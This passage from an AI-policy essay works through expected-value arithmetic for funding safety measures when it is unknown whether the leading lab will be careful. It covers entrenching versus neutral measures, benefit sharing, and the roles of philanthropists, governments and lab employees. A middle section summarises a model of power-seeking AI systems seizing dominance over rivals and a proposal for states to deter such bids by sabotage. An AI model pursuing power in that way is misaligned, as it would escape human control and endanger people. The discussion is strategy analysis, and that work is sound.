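Cancelling out is not a sufficient reason to stop, however. If the second funder will back B whatever happens, the first funder's money still moves $p$ by 5 points compared with where it would have been. It is still worth 2 points, and the neutral measure is still worth 4. The harder case arises when the money is more powerful. Suppose that each funder can move $p$ by 15 points, worth 6:

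| First funder's choice | Second funder backs B | Second funder buys neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Backs A | 0 | 10 |
| Buys neutral | −2 | 8 |

The entries are gains as the first funder judges them, and the second funder's table is the mirror image. Each funder does better by backing a favourite, whatever the other does, but if both do so, each gets 0 when they could have had 8. They need an agreement and some way to check that both are keeping it.

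Backing a favourite is right when it would move $p$ a long way and the other side would neither respond nor make a deal. It is also right when people who started with different favourites come to agree on which leader is more careful, because then nobody is funding the rival. On the evidence of 2026, neither case applies to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Waiting to learn more

A funder that could wait until it knew who led would buy the entrenching measure under A and the neutral one under B. Its expected gain would be $10p + 4(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$ that is 7 points, compared with 4 for acting now, so waiting would be worthwhile even if the delay reduced the measures' effect by up to 43%.

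Nobody will get information that good. If the funder receives a hint that is right three times in four, its expected gain from waiting is 4.75, and waiting is worthwhile only if the delay reduces that gain by no more than 16%. A hint that is right two-thirds of the time or less is useless at $p = 0.5$, because the funder would buy the neutral measure whatever it heard. The current leader's name is a weak hint of this kind, since the lead changes about every four months. A leader giving up several months of its lead for safety would be a much better hint.

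Some mistakes are permanent, which complicates waiting. A government can lift an export control and a company can later publish weights it kept secret, but nobody can recall leaked weights or chips that have already shipped. Protecting something now therefore leaves both options open. In the example, suppose someone could lift the entrenching measure after learning that B leads, when only a quarter of the harm had happened. The measure would then do 2 points of harm under B instead of 8, and its expected gain would be $12p - 2$. It would beat the neutral measure above $p = 0.5$ instead of 0.67.

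Someone other than the leader has to lift a measure that locks in its lead, because a reckless leader will not relax the security that protects it. The US Commerce Department can withdraw its own chip rules, but Huawei would keep the customers and experience it gained while the rules were in force.

To keep choices open, *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend heavily on the ability to regulate well later. The measures include reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, model testing, better pay for technical staff, and security for model weights. Security is on the list because a government can't control how anyone uses a model that a foreign power has already stolen. So weight security, which usually counts as entrenching the leader, can also be the measure that preserves the most options.

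They also think a rule is less likely to be lifted once it is in place than the example implies. Regulation tends to stick, and Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. They cite SB 1047 as a warning. This vetoed California bill would have covered only models costing over $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek had trained the base for a leading model in a final run that apparently cost under $6 million. An agency could have updated such a threshold much faster than a legislature. How easily a rule can be reversed therefore depends on who made it as well as on what it does.

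Winter and Bullock go further, arguing that almost any amount of public money is justified because even a 5% chance of helping with a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would repay it. This overstates the case. Such spending is better than nothing, but the same money could go to work with a 50% chance of helping, and skilled people are scarcer than money.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyses a regulator that doesn't know what a company wants or what it has privately learned. The company chooses how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. It discovers dangers both by scaling up and by waiting. The policy with the best guaranteed result is a cap that moves as public evidence comes in, set at the level the regulator would choose if it ran the project itself. The company can go slower than the cap without penalty. In the model, the company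 gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than society does, so whenever the company wants to wait, waiting is good for society too.

A cap like this suits a situation where the leader is unknown, because the regulator doesn't need to judge who is leading. Among policies with the same guarantee, it is also the only one that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon halfway, under the model's conditions. But the model has one company and no race, so in practice a common rule would have to impose the cap on every competitor. The model also assumes that whatever is better for society is better for the company, which wouldn't hold if a chief executive were planning to seize power.

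Funders can decide in advance what would change their minds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends explicit triggers tied to observable events, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks unaided, or AI automating more than half of AI research. The software trigger is close, since at the pace METR measured, AI would reach tasks of two working weeks in about six months. Mengesha wants companies and governments to file such plans with a public registry, including what they would do and what resources they would commit. A foundation could write a similar plan for its reserve, specifying which event would release the money, to which class of measure, and how fast.

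### Making it less costly to lose

A third class of measures reduces the lead or what the loser stands to lose. Shortening the lead has the opposite effect of the entrenching measure. In the example, it subtracts 10 points under A and adds 8 under B, for an expected gain of $8 - 18p$, so it beats the neutral measure only when $p$ is below 0.22. Between 0.22 and 0.67, the neutral measure beats both shortening the lead and the entrenching measure. Funding an entrenching measure together with its reverse is not a substitute for a neutral measure, because their effects cancel and the money is wasted.

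Sharing the benefits of AI is different, because it can leave the lead alone. Armstrong and colleagues' race model shows how it could work. Take the earlier case with an enmity of 1, and suppose that whoever wins must give the loser a fraction $\sigma$ of the prize. Cutting corners to win is then worth $(s-\Delta)(1-\sigma)$ to the follower and losing is worth $s\sigma$, where $s$ is the leader's safety level and $\Delta$ its lead. The follower holds back as long as

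$$s \le \Delta\,\frac{1-\sigma}{1-2\sigma}.$$

| Loser's share of the prize | Leader's safety level with a lead of 0.3 | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 70% |
| 10% | 34% | 66% |
| 25% | 45% | 55% |
| 33% | 60% | 40% |

A promise to share a quarter of the prize makes the leader as careful as a 50% longer lead would, no matter who is ahead. Small promises have little effect.

The follower has to believe the promise to share profits, and a winner with overwhelming power might not keep it. Sharing technology before the race ends, as in Stafford and Trager's deal, would be more believable than a pledge to pay afterwards. If China's government fears domination more than poverty, a share of American profits also won't make losing much more acceptable.

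Todd recommends a "grand bargain" in which countries receive a share of the benefits they find acceptable in return for not trying to rush ahead. The aim is to keep countries that expect an AI boom to leave them permanently behind from starting a pre-emptive war. Todd also wants middle powers such as Britain, the EU, Japan and South Korea to develop enough expertise to vet American models and press for stronger safety measures. This would constrain an American leader without giving its lead to anyone else.

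Whether a shorter lead produces a balance of power depends on how fast the leader could use its advantage. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model AI systems that seek power for themselves. The first such system ends up dominant if it can prepare an attack on its rivals before the next one catches up and prepares a defence, that is, if

$$\text{attack time} < \text{lag} + \text{defence time}.$$

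Suppose an attack takes three months to prepare and a defence takes one, so several powers survive only if the followers are less than two months behind the leader. Cutting a seven-month American lead over China to four months would then make no difference, while two companies that are weeks apart would already balance each other. Faster defences also help, but if the lag alone is longer than the attack time, no defence would be ready soon enough.

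Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer several powers to one. If each AI system has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single winner would probably not share them, but about a tenth of a large population would side with humanity, which might be enough to protect it. They concede that long conflicts between the systems could make this outcome worse than having a single winner, and note that anyone who prefers a single power can reverse all their advice.

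States could also preserve a balance by threat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, in which each state deters the others from a bid for dominance by being ready to sabotage it. This doesn't depend on who leads, but it works only if a rival notices the bid in time, and a mistaken alarm could start a war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, assurances and resilience to threats of preventive war. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, similarly treat stability among competitors as a precondition for enjoying AI's benefits. Restraint and resilience seem better to fund, since they don't require anyone to come close to a war.

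### Conditions for each tilt

An entrenching measure also changes who leads. With the measure in place, the chance of a good outcome is 80% under A and 22% under B. If A is ahead today and the measure makes A 5 points likelier to lead later, that adds 0.05 × 58, or 2.9 points. If B is ahead today, it subtracts the same amount. Combining this with the possibility of lifting the measure gives the following values of $p$, above which the entrenching measure beats the neutral one:

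| Who is ahead today | Nobody can lift it | Someone else can lift it early |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Neither | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.83 | 0.72 |

With $p$ between 0.15 and 0.6, tilting the portfolio towards measures that lock in the leader requires either a careful actor that is already ahead or an outsider who can end the measures, and preferably both. Measures that help whoever leads, such as basic security against criminals, don't require either condition.

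Tilting the portfolio towards measures that shorten the lead requires strong evidence that the likely leader is reckless and a rival close enough for the change to matter. Benefit sharing requires the loser to be able to enforce the winner's promise to share, or to see that the winner is keeping it. If none of these conditions holds, the money should stay in neutral measures.

### A philanthropist

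A foundation can't impose export controls or issue licences, but it can pay for research, outside evaluators and advice to governments. Its budget is small compared with what companies and states spend, so it should fund work the field lacks.

Companies have a commercial reason to protect their model weights, and governments already run the chip controls. Shared protections have no such sponsor, and Mengesha points out that everyone benefits a little from the ability to absorb a disaster while a few organisations bear the costs of building it, so they build too little. The field as a whole probably puts more into entrenching measures than the example supports. A philanthropist should give most of their money to neutral measures and some to the groundwork for sharing benefits, and could hold back about 15% (the minimax-regret share with diminishing returns) to spend if an event on their list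 of triggers occurs.

### A government

A government can use all three kinds of measure, but it is also a party to the race. American officials may feel sure that a careful leader is likely because an American one is. The two are different. Suppose that an American company has an 85% chance of leading, that an American leader has a 60% chance of being careful, and that a Chinese one has a 30% chance. Then

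$$p = 0.85 \times 0.6 + 0.15 \times 0.3 = 0.56,$$

which is below the basic threshold of 0.67.

The government could raise $p$ in two ways. Increasing the chance of an American leader from 85% to 90% would raise the overall chance of a good outcome by 0.6 points. Increasing the chance that an American leader is careful from 60% to 70% would raise it by 3.4 points. Even if a Chinese leader offered no chance of a good outcome, the extra 5 points of American leadership would add only 2.7 points. Rules about how American companies behave are therefore a better use of officials' effort than a slightly longer lead, provided the rules don't shorten the lead much.

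Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, reach a compatible conclusion from Cold War history. They advise the United States to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes by making its AI industry and defences more resilient, without trying to change the pace of progress. Resilience is not perfectly neutral, since Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, finds that even a modest advantage in it could grow into a decisive competitive edge. But any country can build its own resilience, and doing so does not reduce anyone else's.

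All of this assumes that the government would use its powers well. *Foundational Beliefs* (2026), a forum post that also recommends a portfolio of strategies, argues that too many people plan around an idealised government when the real one has been fighting Anthropic. Because of this concern, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list and suggest instead that the law should let officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Someone who distrusts the current administration should apply the reckless leader's column to the state as well, and prefer measures that inform officials to those that let them choose a winner.

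### A lab employee

Many employees of AI companies are about to become rich, and Leicht expects them to spend some of the money on AI policy once their companies go public. Leicht worries that most of it will go through the same few organisations, inviting others to spend against them, and proposes that donors start building a range of organisations with uncorrelated bets before the money arrives.

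AI company employees are badly placed to estimate $p$, because they tend to join a company they trust and their shares pay off if it wins. An Anthropic employee who supports a rule that would protect Anthropic's lead can usefully ask whether the rule would still look good if OpenAI were in front, and an OpenAI employee can ask the same about Anthropic. If the answer changes, that person judges the measure to be leader-specific, and someone at the other company is probably preparing to fund its opposite.

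The shares also affect when to fund each kind of measure. If the employer ends up leading, its staff will have plenty of money to give later, when they will also know more about how it behaves. If it falls behind, they will have less. Early donations should therefore go mainly to neutral measures that would help if another company led.

Employees can press their own company to accept a leader's obligations before it has a long lead, and they can do this more cheaply than a foundation or government can. One such obligation is a rule that no single executive can copy or retrain the best model. In the example's terms, this pressure makes their company more likely to be leader A if it leads. By the earlier arithmetic, if the company has a 35% chance of leading and its staff make it 10 points more likely to be careful, the overall chance of a good outcome rises by $0.35 \times 0.1 \times 40$,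 or 1.4 points, and employees of rival companies have no reason to spend money cancelling that gain.
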